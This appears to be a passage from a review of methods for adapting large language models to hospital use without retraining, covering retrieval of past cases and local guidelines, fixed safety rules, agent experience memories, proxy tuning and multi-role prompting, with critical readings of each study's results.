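Local cases seem more useful when the answer depends on local practice. The best evidence comes from *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system that recommends antibiotics for patients admitted with pneumonia, using the records of 331 patients at two Beijing hospitals. They set aside 70 of the first hospital's 233 patients for testing and used the second hospital's 98 patients for an external test. The system combined retrieved guidelines, written rules and the five most similar past cases, including their treatments.

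In the test at the first hospital, the full system with DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 of 0.811 for choosing the right drugs and 0.754 when the dose also had to be right. Without the similar cases, these scores fell to 0.716 and 0.595. Removing the cases lowered performance more than removing either the guidelines or the rules did.

The reference answers may explain some of this benefit. Two respiratory physicians decided on the correct treatment for each patient, but they worked from what the hospital's doctors had prescribed. Showing the model past prescriptions from the same hospital would help it match local habits, including any that were poor practice.

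These studies don't establish how many examples a hospital needs. Two used three examples and one used five, and none reports comparing different numbers. A sensible first test would compare zero, three and five examples on the same cases, with every test patient kept out of the pool of examples. Longer prompts cost more, and whole admission notes may bring in the kind of irrelevant text that lowered accuracy in earlier tests. Zhang and colleagues avoided some of this by having an LLM summarise each case first.

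For the woman with the kidney infection, the five most similar past patients would probably all have received ceftriaxone, because few patients are allergic to it. A model that copied their treatment would recommend the drug that once caused her severe reaction. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support*, warn about repeating a single treatment in this way. In their sample prompt, two past patients received the same dose of the same painkiller, and the model recommended it again. They suggest choosing more varied cases and filtering them by diagnosis, date or type of drug. For this woman, the filter would also have to cover allergies.

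### Retrieving local guidelines and drug lists

A hospital's antibiotic guide states what its doctors should do, including for unusual patients who may not appear among the past cases. A short guide can go into the prompt whole. For a long one, the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the relevant parts and adds them to the prompt. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* (Morales, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes each step at the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo.

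1. Splitting: staff separated the hospital's guide by infection, and a program cut the text into 249 passages of up to 1,000 characters.
2. Indexing: an embedding model turned each passage into a vector. The database stored the vector with the passage and the name of its protocol.
3. Searching: the system turned the doctor's question into a vector with the same embedding model and found the passages with the highest cosine similarity.
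4. Inserting: the system put those passages into the prompt, and GPT-4 wrote an answer that had to cite the protocol.

Twenty physicians tested the system on ten simulated cases and recorded 120 responses. The system retrieved a protocol for 83% of the responses, and 71% of those were correct, so only about 59% of all responses both had a retrieved protocol and were correct. Morales and colleagues attribute most wrong antibiotic recommendations to the system's failure to find the right protocol. They did not test GPT-4 without the guide, so the study can't show how much retrieval helped.

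Splitting the guide into passages can cause errors that nobody would make when reading the whole page. Its meningitis table, as published in the paper, has two rows for pneumococcus. One recommends ceftriaxone alone, and the other adds vancomycin for strains that ceftriaxone controls less well, but that condition is in the column for alternative drugs. This may be only a printing error in the journal. A doctor would work out what the table means, but a program that merges each row into a line of text would index the condition as a treatment. Someone who knows the guide should therefore read the passages after splitting.

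The clearest evidence that retrieval can help comes from *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (August 2026), which compared the same models with and without a German guideline on oral and jaw surgery. Retrieval cut the share of answers with invented content from 42% to 4%, according to an automated grader. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on the grader's scale (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80), with most of the gain in weaker models. In a small test of 20 questions from a second guideline, invented content fell from 40% to 4%.

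These conditions were favourable because the questions came from the guideline that the system searched, so the answer was always there. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder search. The system searched research abstracts, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines, and gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B the 16 best-matching passages for each of 200 questions. Half of the questions came from patients and half resembled American licensing exam questions. Eighteen medical experts judged the passages and the answers.

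Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The passages supported a third of the statements that a correct answer had to include. For exam-style questions, which contain long case histories, 15% of passages were relevant, compared with 28% for patients' questions. For the woman with the kidney infection, a short search for "kidney infection, severe ceftriaxone allergy" would probably work better than searching with her whole admission note.

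The models also had trouble using what the search found. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. With retrieval, the share of its answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62%, a net loss of 12 answers out of 200 that may be partly due to chance. On a larger set of exam questions, accuracy fell by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for Llama.

Kim and colleagues recovered these losses with two changes. They trained a small separate model to remove irrelevant passages, and had the LLM draft an answer to use as the search query. Together, the changes raised Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, a harder exam, but nothing on three exams where it already did well. These are the best results among six settings for the number of passages, so a hospital should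 expect somewhat smaller gains.

Searching a hospital's own guide is more like the German test than like searching all of medicine. The guide is small and contains facts that no general model could provide, such as local resistance rates. Adding Wikipedia and thousands of abstracts to the same index would make the right passage harder to find.

When passages are too long for the prompt, software has to shorten them. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the effect of this by giving MedGemma 4B half of a research abstract. One half gave an accuracy of 44.5%, close to the full abstract's 45.8%, while the other gave 13.8%, well below the 34.5% the model scored with no abstract at all. They advise keeping the beginning of a text and cutting the end, but their methods section defines the better version as the one that kept the final half. The other results fit that definition, since the model scored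 41.9% with only the results sentences and 28.9% with only the background. Hospitals should ignore this advice until the contradiction is resolved, and keep whole passages where they can.

The model could recommend the hospital's preferred treatment for the woman with the kidney infection if it had the right passage from the local guide. Suppose the guide recommends ceftriaxone for kidney infections, or amikacin for patients with a severe allergy to ceftriaxone. The model would then recommend amikacin. But amikacin can damage the kidneys, and the guide's warning about patients with poor kidney function might be in a general passage that the search didn't return.

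### Fixed rules

A rule can prevent this error even when the search doesn't retrieve the warning. The hospital can include the rule in every prompt, although the model may overlook it, or put it in a separate program that checks each recommendation before anyone sees it. The program needs structured data, such as a kidney test result in its own field, and a clinician has to define what it should block.

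Zhang and colleagues put rules written by physicians into the prompt. The rules covered severity, likely bacteria, drug combinations to avoid, and limits for patients with poor liver or kidney function. The researchers also tested every combination of rules, guideline retrieval and similar cases on the 70 test patients at the first hospital. The table gives the F1 scores with DeepSeek-V3.

| Added to the model | Right drugs | Right drugs and doses |
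|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.491 | 0.408 |
| Similar cases | 0.625 | 0.566 |
| Guidelines | 0.645 | 0.564 |
| Rules | 0.723 | 0.623 |
| Guidelines and rules | 0.716 | 0.595 |
| Cases and guidelines | 0.743 | 0.647 |
| Cases and rules | 0.784 | 0.712 |
| All three | 0.811 | 0.754 |

Rules helped more than any other single addition. Adding guideline retrieval to the rules gave no further benefit until the model also had similar past cases. This may be because the physicians' rules already contained the most important parts of the guidelines. A hospital with little time could start with rules and a store of past cases, then add retrieval if testing shows it is needed.

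The paper doesn't report what share of errors the rules removed, but the F1 scores allow an estimate. Without rules, the system with cases and guidelines fell short of a perfect score by 0.257 for drugs and 0.353 for drugs and doses. Adding the rules closed about 26% of the first gap and 30% of the second. When the rules were added to the bare model, before the cases and guidelines, they closed 46% and 36% of its larger gaps. The estimate therefore depends on the order in which the components are added, just as estimates of how much each cause contributes to a drop in accuracy depend on the order in which the causes are considered.

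At the second hospital, the full system scored 0.861 for drugs and 0.850 for drugs and doses, compared with 0.416 and 0.313 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. These scores are higher than at the first hospital, which is unusual for an external test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second hospital's patients were easier because their treatments were simpler and less varied. Quinolones, the family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin, made up 72% of the antibiotics there, compared with 53% in the first hospital's test set. If each of the second hospital's 79 quinolone entries belonged to a different patient, about four in five patients there received one.

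A simpler program that always recommended the most common quinolone might therefore have scored well too, but the study didn't test one. The prompt also listed drugs by how often doctors use them, and the researchers acknowledge that this order could have steered the model towards common ones. The external result is encouraging but weak evidence that the system would work in a hospital with more varied infections. The second hospital's records also date from 2019, so the study didn't test how the system would handle current resistance.

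Changing the model affected the kind of error as well as the score. With the same cases, guidelines and rules, GPT-4o recommended 91% of the right drugs at the first hospital, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-V3. But only 70% of the drugs GPT-4o recommended were right, compared with 84% for DeepSeek-V3. Following GPT-4o's recommendations would have given patients more antibiotics they didn't need, which encourages resistance. A hospital that replaces the model has to repeat the test even if it keeps everything else the same.

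Respiratory physicians reviewed 45 of the full system's errors and judged 43 safe but not the best choice. The other two were potentially unsafe, and in both the system had not adequately accounted for the patient's liver or kidney function. The prompt's rules covered this problem, so including a rule in the prompt didn't guarantee that the model would apply it.

For the woman with the kidney infection, a program outside the model would be safer. It could block any recommendation of amikacin when a patient's kidneys filter less than 30 millilitres per minute, and send the case to a pharmacist. Her kidneys filter 25 millilitres per minute, so the program would stop the order whatever the model had written. The program should also stop the order if the kidney result is missing, because otherwise a broken data feed would disable the protection unnoticed.

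Fixed rules catch only the errors that someone anticipated, and having too many rules can do harm. Garza and colleagues point out that clinicians often override alerts from older rule-based systems because so many are irrelevant. A hospital could test new rules on past cases before using them, to see how often they would have interrupted a doctor and how often the interruption would have been justified.

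All four methods also go out of date. If ciprofloxacin resistance fell to 5% next year, staff would have to correct the line in the prompt, replace the passage in the index, review the rules and remove past cases that reflect the old advice. If they updated only the guide, the model would receive contradictory information and might follow the older version. One person should be responsible for all these changes and rerun the local test after each one. If an agent also retrieves lessons from its own earlier attempts, staff would have to keep those lessons current too.

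## Giving an agent a memory of earlier cases

Staff have to write or collect every instruction, document and rule described so far. An agent can also add to its own instructions through an experience memory, which is a store of lessons from its earlier attempts. When a similar case comes up, software retrieves one or more of these lessons. The store can be updated without retraining the model.

Researchers also use "memory" to mean other things. *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an index that helps an agent find documents in one patient's long record. Such an index contains no lessons from other patients, so a hospital should ask a vendor that mentions memory which kind it means.

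### From an attempt to a lesson

Suppose the agent from the potassium example is used at a hospital that has its own label for the test. An experience memory could stop the agent from searching for the wrong code again. This takes five steps.

1. Collecting: the agent works through practice tasks, and software saves every search, result and order. Here the search returns nothing, and the agent reports that the patient has no potassium result.
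2. Judging: a clinician, a stored answer or another LLM decides that the report is wrong.
3. Writing: an LLM reads the attempt and the verdict, then writes a lesson, such as "An empty result can mean a wrong code, so check the local list of test names first."
4. Indexing: an embedding model turns the task into a vector, as it does with passages from a guideline, and the software stores the vector with the lesson.
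5. Retrieving: when a clinician later asks for another patient's sodium, the software finds the most similar stored task and puts its lesson in the prompt.

Papers often call this approach "training-free" because the weights don't change, but the second step still needs labelled cases or a judge. The review *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes agents that improve without human annotation, using signals such as agreement with guidelines and patients' outcomes. These signals are easy to collect but can mislead. In the Kenyan study, for example, checking for agreement with guidelines missed most of the harmful advice.

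*ReflecTool*, by Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), was an early clinical system of this kind. It saved successful solutions from a very small training set, along with notes on how each tool had worked. For a new task, it retrieved similar solutions, and a checking step used the notes to correct the agent's use of tools. Across 18 clinical tasks, it scored about 3 points higher than other agent methods and more than 10 points higher than LLMs alone.

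### Lessons without patient details

*Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* presents a memory called SELSM for models of about 30 billion parameters, which a hospital could run on its own machines. The agent attempted each practice task three times in a simulated record system with invented patients. DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model, judged every step and wrote a lesson about it, explaining why a correct step worked or giving the rule that would have prevented a mistake.

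The lessons could not include patient numbers, server addresses or values from a particular case. According to the paper, this restriction was meant to make the lessons reusable. The patients were invented, so there was no privacy to protect. A lesson about potassium can therefore explain how to calculate the dose from the shortfall, but it should not include the local threshold or the drug's code. The agent still has to get those from the text supplied with each *MedAgentBench* task, so this kind of memory can't replace an up-to-date list of local codes.

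SELSM looks for a lesson before each step, in two stages. It first compares the clinician's request with those in the memory and keeps the five closest. It then compares the agent's current state, meaning the request and everything that has happened since, with the steps stored under those five requests. It returns the closest match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.9.

The first stage is needed because the same state can occur in very different tasks. An agent that has just found a potassium result might need to report the number or order a drug. A search based on the state alone could return a lesson about ordering when the clinician only wanted the number. The second stage is needed because one task has many steps, and advice on choosing a search code does not help an agent about to write an order.

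Removing the two-stage search lowered Qwen3-30B's success rate from 71.3% to 56.7%. Almost all of the loss was in lookups, where success fell from 69.3% to 41.3%. That was lower than the 52.7% the model achieved on lookups without any memory.

The table shows the share of the 300 *MedAgentBench* tasks that each model completed correctly. A-Mem and ExpeL are general-purpose memories. According to the paper, A-Mem and similar methods keep the raw text of earlier attempts, while ExpeL extracts lessons from them.

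| Model | No memory | A-Mem | ExpeL | SELSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48.7% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3% | 24.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| GLM4-32B | 23.7% | 19.7% | 20.7% | 51.0% |
| Average | 41.2% | 30.4% | 45.6% | 60.9% |

The paper attributes A-Mem's poor results to patient details in its notes, which could make irrelevant cases look similar to the current one. But about 85% of the average drop comes from Qwen3-32B, whose success on actions such as placing orders fell from 52.0% to 12.7%. With Qwen3-30B, the same memory raised success on actions from 44.7% to 64.7% and lowered it on lookups from 52.7% to 30.7%. Patient details alone can't easily explain such different effects on two closely related models. The models may also have differed in how well they handled the format of A-Mem's notes.

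Raw records of earlier attempts can also work well outside medicine. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) gave a small model whole past attempts at simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 83.6% of new tasks, compared with 29.9% without these records and 34.7% with A-Mem in another team's test. However, the records came from a scripted expert, so they were cleaner than an LLM's own, and the two teams' set-ups may have differed.

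Some of SELSM's gain may come from its judge, DeepSeek V3.2, which is a stronger model than the ones that used its lessons. The paper doesn't report what happens when a small model writes its own lessons. This matters less to a hospital than to a researcher, because the large outside model has to be given only simulated cases, and the local model can then use the lessons with real patients.

### Completed tasks with wrong results

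With SELSM, Qwen3-30B finished all 300 tasks without a technical failure, but 86 (28.7%) ended with a wrong result. Forty of these were among the 150 tasks that required an action. Without memory, 36.3% of tasks ended with a wrong result, and another 15% stopped because of an invalid call or too many steps.

The memory therefore reduced both kinds of failure, but every remaining failure was a wrong answer that appeared to have been completed successfully. The paper describes these as more "benign" than technical failures. In a hospital, they could be more dangerous, because staff will notice an order that the system rejects but may carry out one with the wrong dose.

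### How new the test tasks were

The paper describes SELSM as a method for tasks the agent hasn't seen, but doesn't report how many practice tasks there were, who wrote them or how closely they resembled the test tasks. The 300 tasks in *MedAgentBench* fall into only ten categories. If the practice tasks came from the same categories, some may have differed from a test task only in the patient and the name of the laboratory test.

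Qwen3-30B took exactly four turns in every task it got right with SELSM, which suggests that the tasks are very alike. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues criticise agent benchmarks in general for testing models on tasks very similar to those used for training. A more convincing test of SELSM would build the memory from nine of the ten categories and test on the tenth.

The same question arises with stronger models. *Medmarks* reports that in *MedAgentBench v2* (Chen, Postelnik and Black, 2025), adding a memory raised GPT-4.1's success rate on the benchmark from 91.0% to 98.0%. Over 300 tasks, that would cut the number of failures from 27 to 6. A hospital should find out whether the lessons came from those same tasks before expecting a similar gain, because a correction is almost certain to help with the mistake that prompted it.

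*MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) separated practice from testing more clearly. An agent based on Qwen-Turbo saw 500 simulated outpatients, asking questions and requesting tests before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Another model graded each visit and wrote short rules for the agent's memory. Zhang then tested the agent on 200 other cases that shared no content with the first 500.

With the memory, the agent needed 0.9 fewer turns per case, and its overall score rose by 0.048. The score is:

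0.6 × quality of the answer − 0.2 × (turns / 10) − 0.1 × (tests / 3) − 0.1 × share of failed test requests

The shorter visits alone would raise the score by 0.018, or 38% of the gain. If all the rest came from better answers, their quality would have improved by about 5 points out of 100, a much smaller benefit than SELSM's. Even this estimate may overstate the benefit in a real clinic, because the memory kept collecting graded lessons during the test.

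### Common cases, rare cases and an older database

Liao and colleagues used *AgentEHR* to test whether a memory still helps when the patients or the record system change. They compared agents on the benchmark's common and rare cases from MIMIC-IV and on cases from the older MIMIC-III. The six tasks are predicting diagnoses, laboratory tests, microbiology tests, prescriptions, procedures and transfers between wards.

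To separate common cases from rare ones, the researchers weighted each case by the average of 1 / (number of times the answer occurs) over all its correct answers. Cases above the mean weight counted as rare. Records in the older database are shorter and denser. For the diagnosis task, they cover an average of 9 days, compared with 371 days in the common set.

Searching these records can take up to 100 steps, so many agents summarise what they have found as they go. An older method, ReSum, replaces the full history with the summary, so anything left out is lost. Suppose an agent sees a slightly low platelet count at step 4 and leaves it out of the summary as unimportant. At step 18, it finds that the patient started heparin a week before that blood test. Together, the two facts suggest a dangerous reaction to heparin, but the agent no longer has the platelet count.

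The researchers' own method, RetroSum, avoids this by rereading the whole history every ten steps and revising the summary to reflect later findings. The agent also keeps the full history alongside the summary. In the example, it could add the platelet count back to the summary at step 20.

RetroSum can also use an experience memory. After each practice case, the model compares its prediction with the correct answer and writes two sets of lessons, one about searching and deciding, the other about what to keep in a summary. For a new patient, the software retrieves the lessons from the practice case whose recent events are most similar to the patient's.

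The table shows the average F1 score over the six tasks for agents using Qwen3-30B. ReasoningBank is a general-purpose memory, and the row for ReflecTool shows the better of its two versions.

| Agent | Common cases | Rare cases | Older database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.140 | 0.107 | 0.119 |
| ReflecTool | 0.159 | 0.130 | 0.148 |
| RetroSum without memory | 0.196 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
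| RetroSum with memory | 0.212 | 0.161 | 0.155 |

Most of RetroSum's advantage comes from the revised summaries. Before rounding, the memory added only 0.016 to F1 on common cases, 0.011 on rare ones and 0.004 on the older database. The paper's headline gain of 29.16% is relative: on common cases, RetroSum with memory scored 0.048 higher in F1 than ReSum.

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers built the memory from 100 labelled cases for each task, all from the common set, and used it unchanged on the other two sets, which probably explains why the benefit shrank. The lessons helped less as the test cases became less similar to those practice cases. On the older database, the memory improved results on three tasks and worsened them on the other three. The researchers tested their results for significance only against ReSum, so even the average gains from the memory could be due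 to chance.

This result is a reason for caution at any hospital that wants to import a memory built elsewhere, but it comes from one small model. The researchers tested four other models only on common cases, where the memory added between 0.019 and 0.065. Those gains may or may not shrink in the same way on the other two sets.

ReflecTool's results also don't fit the pattern. Its practice cases came from the common set too, yet it beat the plain agent by more on the older database than on either of the other sets. This may be because its lessons are about using tools, and the agents had the same tools throughout. Its checking step could also have helped, with or without a memory.

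ReasoningBank scored below the plain agent on all three sets, but its lessons were not necessarily bad. In the diagnosis task on common cases, nearly 500 of the 528 attempts reached the 100-step limit, so the agent was mostly getting stuck. With the larger Qwen3-Next-80B, ReasoningBank raised the average score on common cases from 0.180 to 0.234. The smaller model may have been less able to use the lessons. If it also wrote them, as the agent's own model does in RetroSum, the lessons may have been worse too. SELSM avoids this last problem by having a stronger model write the lessons.

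### What the low scores mean

The best average score in the study was 0.288, from Grok 4.1 Fast with RetroSum and its memory. This is far too low for an agent to enter orders without review, but it doesn't mean most answers were harmful. As in *ClinEnv*, a reasonable answer can count as an error because the answer key is the hospital's own records. In the laboratory task, common cases have an average of 30 correct tests out of 1,170 possible.

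The diagnosis task is in one respect easier than it sounds, because the benchmark sets the time of the prediction just before discharge. In a sample run published with the paper, the agent opens the discharge summary, which lists the main diagnoses, and matches them to official categories. This is closer to medical coding than to diagnosis. Even so, Qwen3-30B scored only 0.251 on the task with the memory. Summaries and lessons can help a weak model navigate a record, but the model still performs poorly.

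### Learning from chest X-ray questions

*Evo-MedAgent* (Shen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gave a memory to models that can read images. The agent answers questions about chest X-rays one at a time, and the researchers reveal the correct answer after each one. The agent then updates three stores. The first holds earlier cases with a short lesson from each, the second holds general rules, and the third records how far to trust each image-analysis tool. The researchers didn't measure the effect of the third store.

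In one case, a 14-year-old had sudden chest pain, fever and fluid around the left lung. The agent diagnosed pneumonia, but the fluid was blood, caused by a spur of bone on a rib. The agent then wrote two rules, including one to check the nearby ribs when fluid on one side comes with sudden chest pain. For a later patient, it retrieved rules about fluid around the lung and correctly diagnosed a tumour with fluid. The version without memory had diagnosed a partly collapsed lung.

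The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly without using any image-analysis tools.

| Memory | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| General rules only | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Earlier cases only | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.87 |

GPT-5-mini's 11-point gain is an average over three random orders of the questions. Its accuracy with both stores ranged from 0.76 to 0.82, so the benefit depended partly on which cases came first. When the models had to write their own answers, accuracy rose substantially, from 0.29 to 0.40 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.21 to 0.38 for Gemini 3 Flash, but most answers were still wrong.

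The memory may also have helped in a way that wouldn't carry over to new patients. The benchmark has 2,500 questions about only 675 cases, or nearly four per case. The agent learns and stores the right answer after each question, and it may later get another question about the same patient. Shen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for patients the agent had already seen. The store of earlier cases, which would benefit most from this overlap, produced most of GPT-5-mini's gain. General rules depend less on recognising a patient, and they added 3 to 5 points on their own.

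A hospital also can't give an agent the right answer within seconds. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback is often late, incomplete or wrong. A patient's final diagnosis may take weeks, and some patients never return.

The choice of cases could also bias the lessons. The questions come from Eurorad, a collection of expert-selected teaching cases, and such collections tend to favour unusual patients. One of the agent's new rules was not to assume pneumonia when there is fluid but no visible sign of pneumonia above it. That rule is reasonable, but an agent with hundreds of lessons from unusual patients might suspect rare diseases too often on an ordinary ward.

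### Wrong lessons and private data

An LLM can write a bad lesson even when it has the right answer. The appendix to *AgentEHR* includes several lessons from a patient with a history of drug dependence. One lesson is that alcohol-related disorders are the most accurate match for barbiturate dependence because they had the highest text similarity (0.580). The patient did have an alcohol-related diagnosis, but alcohol and barbiturates are different drugs. An agent that followed this lesson could give the next patient with barbiturate dependence a false diagnosis of an alcohol-related disorder.

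Other lessons from the same patient contain factual errors. One mislabels the code F17200, which stands for nicotine dependence, as a cocaine-related disorder, and another links it to barbiturates. A third gives 70 to 100 milligrams per decilitre as the reference range for blood alcohol, but a sober person's level is close to zero.

The lessons also conflict on how to handle the patient's positive test for tricyclic antidepressants. Under these lessons, the part of the agent that makes decisions should treat the result as a sign of medication use and leave it off the list of diagnoses, but the part that writes summaries should flag it as an active condition with its own code.

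Errors in a memory can also spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that an agent tends to follow the records it retrieves. If it copies a mistake and stores the new attempt, later attempts can repeat the mistake. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of a simulated driving agent, its performance dropped quickly within 500 runs, even though they stored nothing new. A clinical agent might behave differently, but the way errors spread through copied records doesn't depend on the subject.

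Private data can enter a memory in the same way. The instructions for writing the *AgentEHR* lessons called for general principles, but the printed lessons include a patient's diagnosis dates and exact test results. MIMIC's dates are shifted to protect patients, but a hospital's own records contain real dates. A lesson with such details could appear in the prompt for a different patient, or leave the hospital if it shared its memory with another hospital. SELSM's rule against including patient details reduces this risk, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge broke it.

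Newer systems are designed to control what enters the memory. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) describes a small model that decides whether to keep each candidate lesson. It has to treat a lasting allergy, a passing symptom and a sensitive identifier differently, even if all three come up in one conversation. *MediSkill-Evo* (2026) keeps clinical strategies, limits on what the agent may do, sources of evidence and procedures for reading images in separate stores, partly to prevent the agent from recording a guess as an observed fact. The paper reports fewer critical failures than with earlier agents, but doesn't claim that the system is safe to use independently.

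Yang and colleagues take a stricter approach, in which people check each of the agent's skills before the agent can use it. This would probably catch errors like the wrong meaning of F17200. However, the agent can then no longer improve without staff time, which removes much of the appeal of letting it write its own memory.

### Trying a memory in a new hospital

The papers on SELSM, RetroSum and Evo-MedAgent don't report any test of a memory built in one hospital and used in another. *AgentEHR* changes the database but stays within one medical centre. SELSM ran in a single simulated record system, and its developers list the lack of testing across hospitals as a limitation. However, Zhang mentions that researchers evaluated one diagnostic agent with a memory, DxEvolve, on outside groups of patients.

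A hospital can run a fairly simple test of whether the lessons help. It would collect lessons from one set of labelled cases, stop adding to the memory, and then run the agent on later patients with and without the lessons. A third run could instead put similar past cases and their correct answers directly into the prompt, as in the antibiotic study described earlier. This method needs the same labels but no written lessons, so if it works just as well, the hospital doesn't need a more complicated system.

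The test should also record which lesson the agent received at each step. If a wrong order follows a bad lesson, staff can then delete the lesson and look for other patients it may have affected. They will also need to search the memory whenever a drug list or guideline changes.

Checking the lessons takes time. In the *AgentEHR* example, one patient's case produced six lessons for making decisions and five for writing summaries. At that rate, 100 practice cases would produce 1,100 lessons, and a pharmacist spending two minutes on each would need about 37 hours to read them all.

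## Combining models and passing uncertain cases to clinicians

A hospital can do two things without changing a model's weights. It can change the model's input with local instructions, documents, rules and memories. It can also combine the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model, and send clinicians the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Adding the word preferences of an older clinical model

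Many clinical models are built on LLMs that newer general models have overtaken. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes Cross-Architecture Proxy Tuning (CAPT), a way to reuse these clinical models. An LLM writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. CAPT adjusts the newer model's probabilities using two older models, a clinical model and the general model it was built from. The difference between the two older models shows what the clinical training changed.

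At each step, CAPT takes the new model's 20 most probable tokens and scores each candidate i:

score(i) = log p_new(i) + α × [log p_clinical(f(i)) − log p_base(f(i))]

It then picks the token with the highest score. The constant α controls the strength of the correction, and the researchers set it to 1. At that value, CAPT in effect multiplies the new model's probability by the ratio of the clinical model's probability to the base model's.

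In one of the paper's examples, CAPT replaced "cardiac" with "perf", the start of "perfusion" (blood flow), in a care plan for a patient who had had surgery on a blood-vessel graft in the forearm. This improved the plan because the staff need to watch the blood flow in the arm. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the new model gives "cardiac" a probability of 0.30 and "perf" 0.10. If clinical training halved the probability of "cardiac" and made "perf" five times as likely, multiplying by those factors gives 0.15 and 0.50, so CAPT writes "perf".

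The function f handles the models' different vocabularies by turning the candidate token into plain text, splitting that text by the older models' rules, and keeping the first piece that isn't a space. This can lose information. If the older models split both "perfusion" and "perforation" after "perf", the two words get the same correction, although one means blood flow and the other a hole in an organ.

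Ronaghi and colleagues combined Qwen3-30B with the clinical model MeLLaMA-13B and its base, LLaMA-2-13B. The table lists F1 and accuracy for classification tasks. For writing tasks, it lists an LLM jury's grade out of 5 and the share of outputs that another LLM judged free of risk.

| Task | MeLLaMA-13B | Qwen3-30B | CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a statement follow from a note? | 0.539 / 53.5% | 0.858 / 85.0% | 0.886 / 88.5% |
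| Medical specialty of a note | 0.080 / 21.0% | 0.140 / 35.0% | 0.135 / 32.0% |
| Follow-up actions in a discharge summary | 0.192 / 78.5% | 0.240 / 54.0% | 0.224 / 58.0% |
| Treatment plan after a procedure | 1.99 / 45.8% | 3.83 / 63.3% | 3.88 / 70.8% |
| Summary of a radiology report | 3.38 / 35.0% | 4.39 / 65.0% | 4.41 / 56.7% |
| Summary of a hospital stay | 2.91 / 14.1% | 3.93 / 30.0% | 3.97 / 31.0% |

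The abstract reports that CAPT "consistently outperforms both models individually", but it beat Qwen3 on only 8 of the 12 measures. Its relative gains and losses almost cancel out, leaving an average improvement of about 0.1%. The larger gains in the abstract, 17.6% and 41.4%, are over two other ways of combining models. One of these, UniTE, averages the models' probabilities, which brings in the weaker model's errors. It did worse than Qwen3 alone on nine measures. CAPT instead uses subtraction to keep only what clinical training changed.

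The changes in risk matter most to a hospital. The share of risk-free treatment plans rose by 7.5 percentage points, while the share of risk-free radiology summaries fell by 8.3. With about 100 outputs per task, either change could be due to chance.

Two physicians also reviewed five treatment plans and found that CAPT had corrected some errors. In one plan, Qwen3 would have recommended early walking to prevent infection, and CAPT changed "infection" to "blood clots", which walking does help prevent. But in an analysis of common tokens, CAPT's correction mostly affected how the text phrased assessments and decisions. The correction was close to zero for diagnoses and other core medical terms, so CAPT seems to transfer the style of clinical notes more than medical knowledge.

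CAPT also needs enough memory for three models and access to token probabilities at every step. This is feasible with open models on a hospital's own machines, but much harder with a vendor's closed model. The researchers did not test whether CAPT recovers accuracy lost when a model is moved to another hospital.

### One model as generalist, specialist and checker

*TAGS* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gets several opinions on each exam question by giving one frozen model different prompts.

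1. The model names the relevant specialty, such as cardiology.
2. Software retrieves solved questions similar to the new one. The model answers once as a generalist and once as a specialist in that field.
3. Software retrieves solved questions whose reasoning resembles each of those answers, and the model answers again in both roles.
4. The model, now prompted as a checker, scores each of the four answers from 0 to 5 for how well the reasoning supports it. The highest score wins.

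TAGS takes nine calls to the model if each answer is checked separately. With GPT-4o, it took 72 seconds per MedQA question, compared with 27.7 seconds for a majority vote over repeated answers.

The researchers used 862 difficult questions from nine sets. The table shows average accuracy over the sets.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 18.0% | 27.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.3% | 31.0% |
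| Step-by-step reasoning with majority vote | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Retrieved solved questions only | 23.1% | 35.4% |
| TAGS | 31.8% | 44.0% |

Retrieval alone accounted for about half of DeepSeek-R1's gain and over a third of GPT-4o's. An experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests that the other parts also help. On one question set, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 20.5% with retrieval, to 30.1% with both roles and a majority vote, and to 35.6% with the full system. That set has only 73 questions, so the last increase amounts to four more correct answers.

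These gains probably won't carry over to ordinary cases. The benchmark selected questions that most strong models got wrong, so almost any change of method had room to help. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. On the PubMedQA questions, which have three possible answers, GPT-4o scored 9% alone and 13% with TAGS, while guessing would score about 33%.

The checker is also the same model as the generalist and the specialist, so it can make the same factual errors. It could give full marks to a well-argued answer based on a wrong drug dose. The fixed rule that blocks amikacin in patients with poor kidney function avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the model getting medical facts right.

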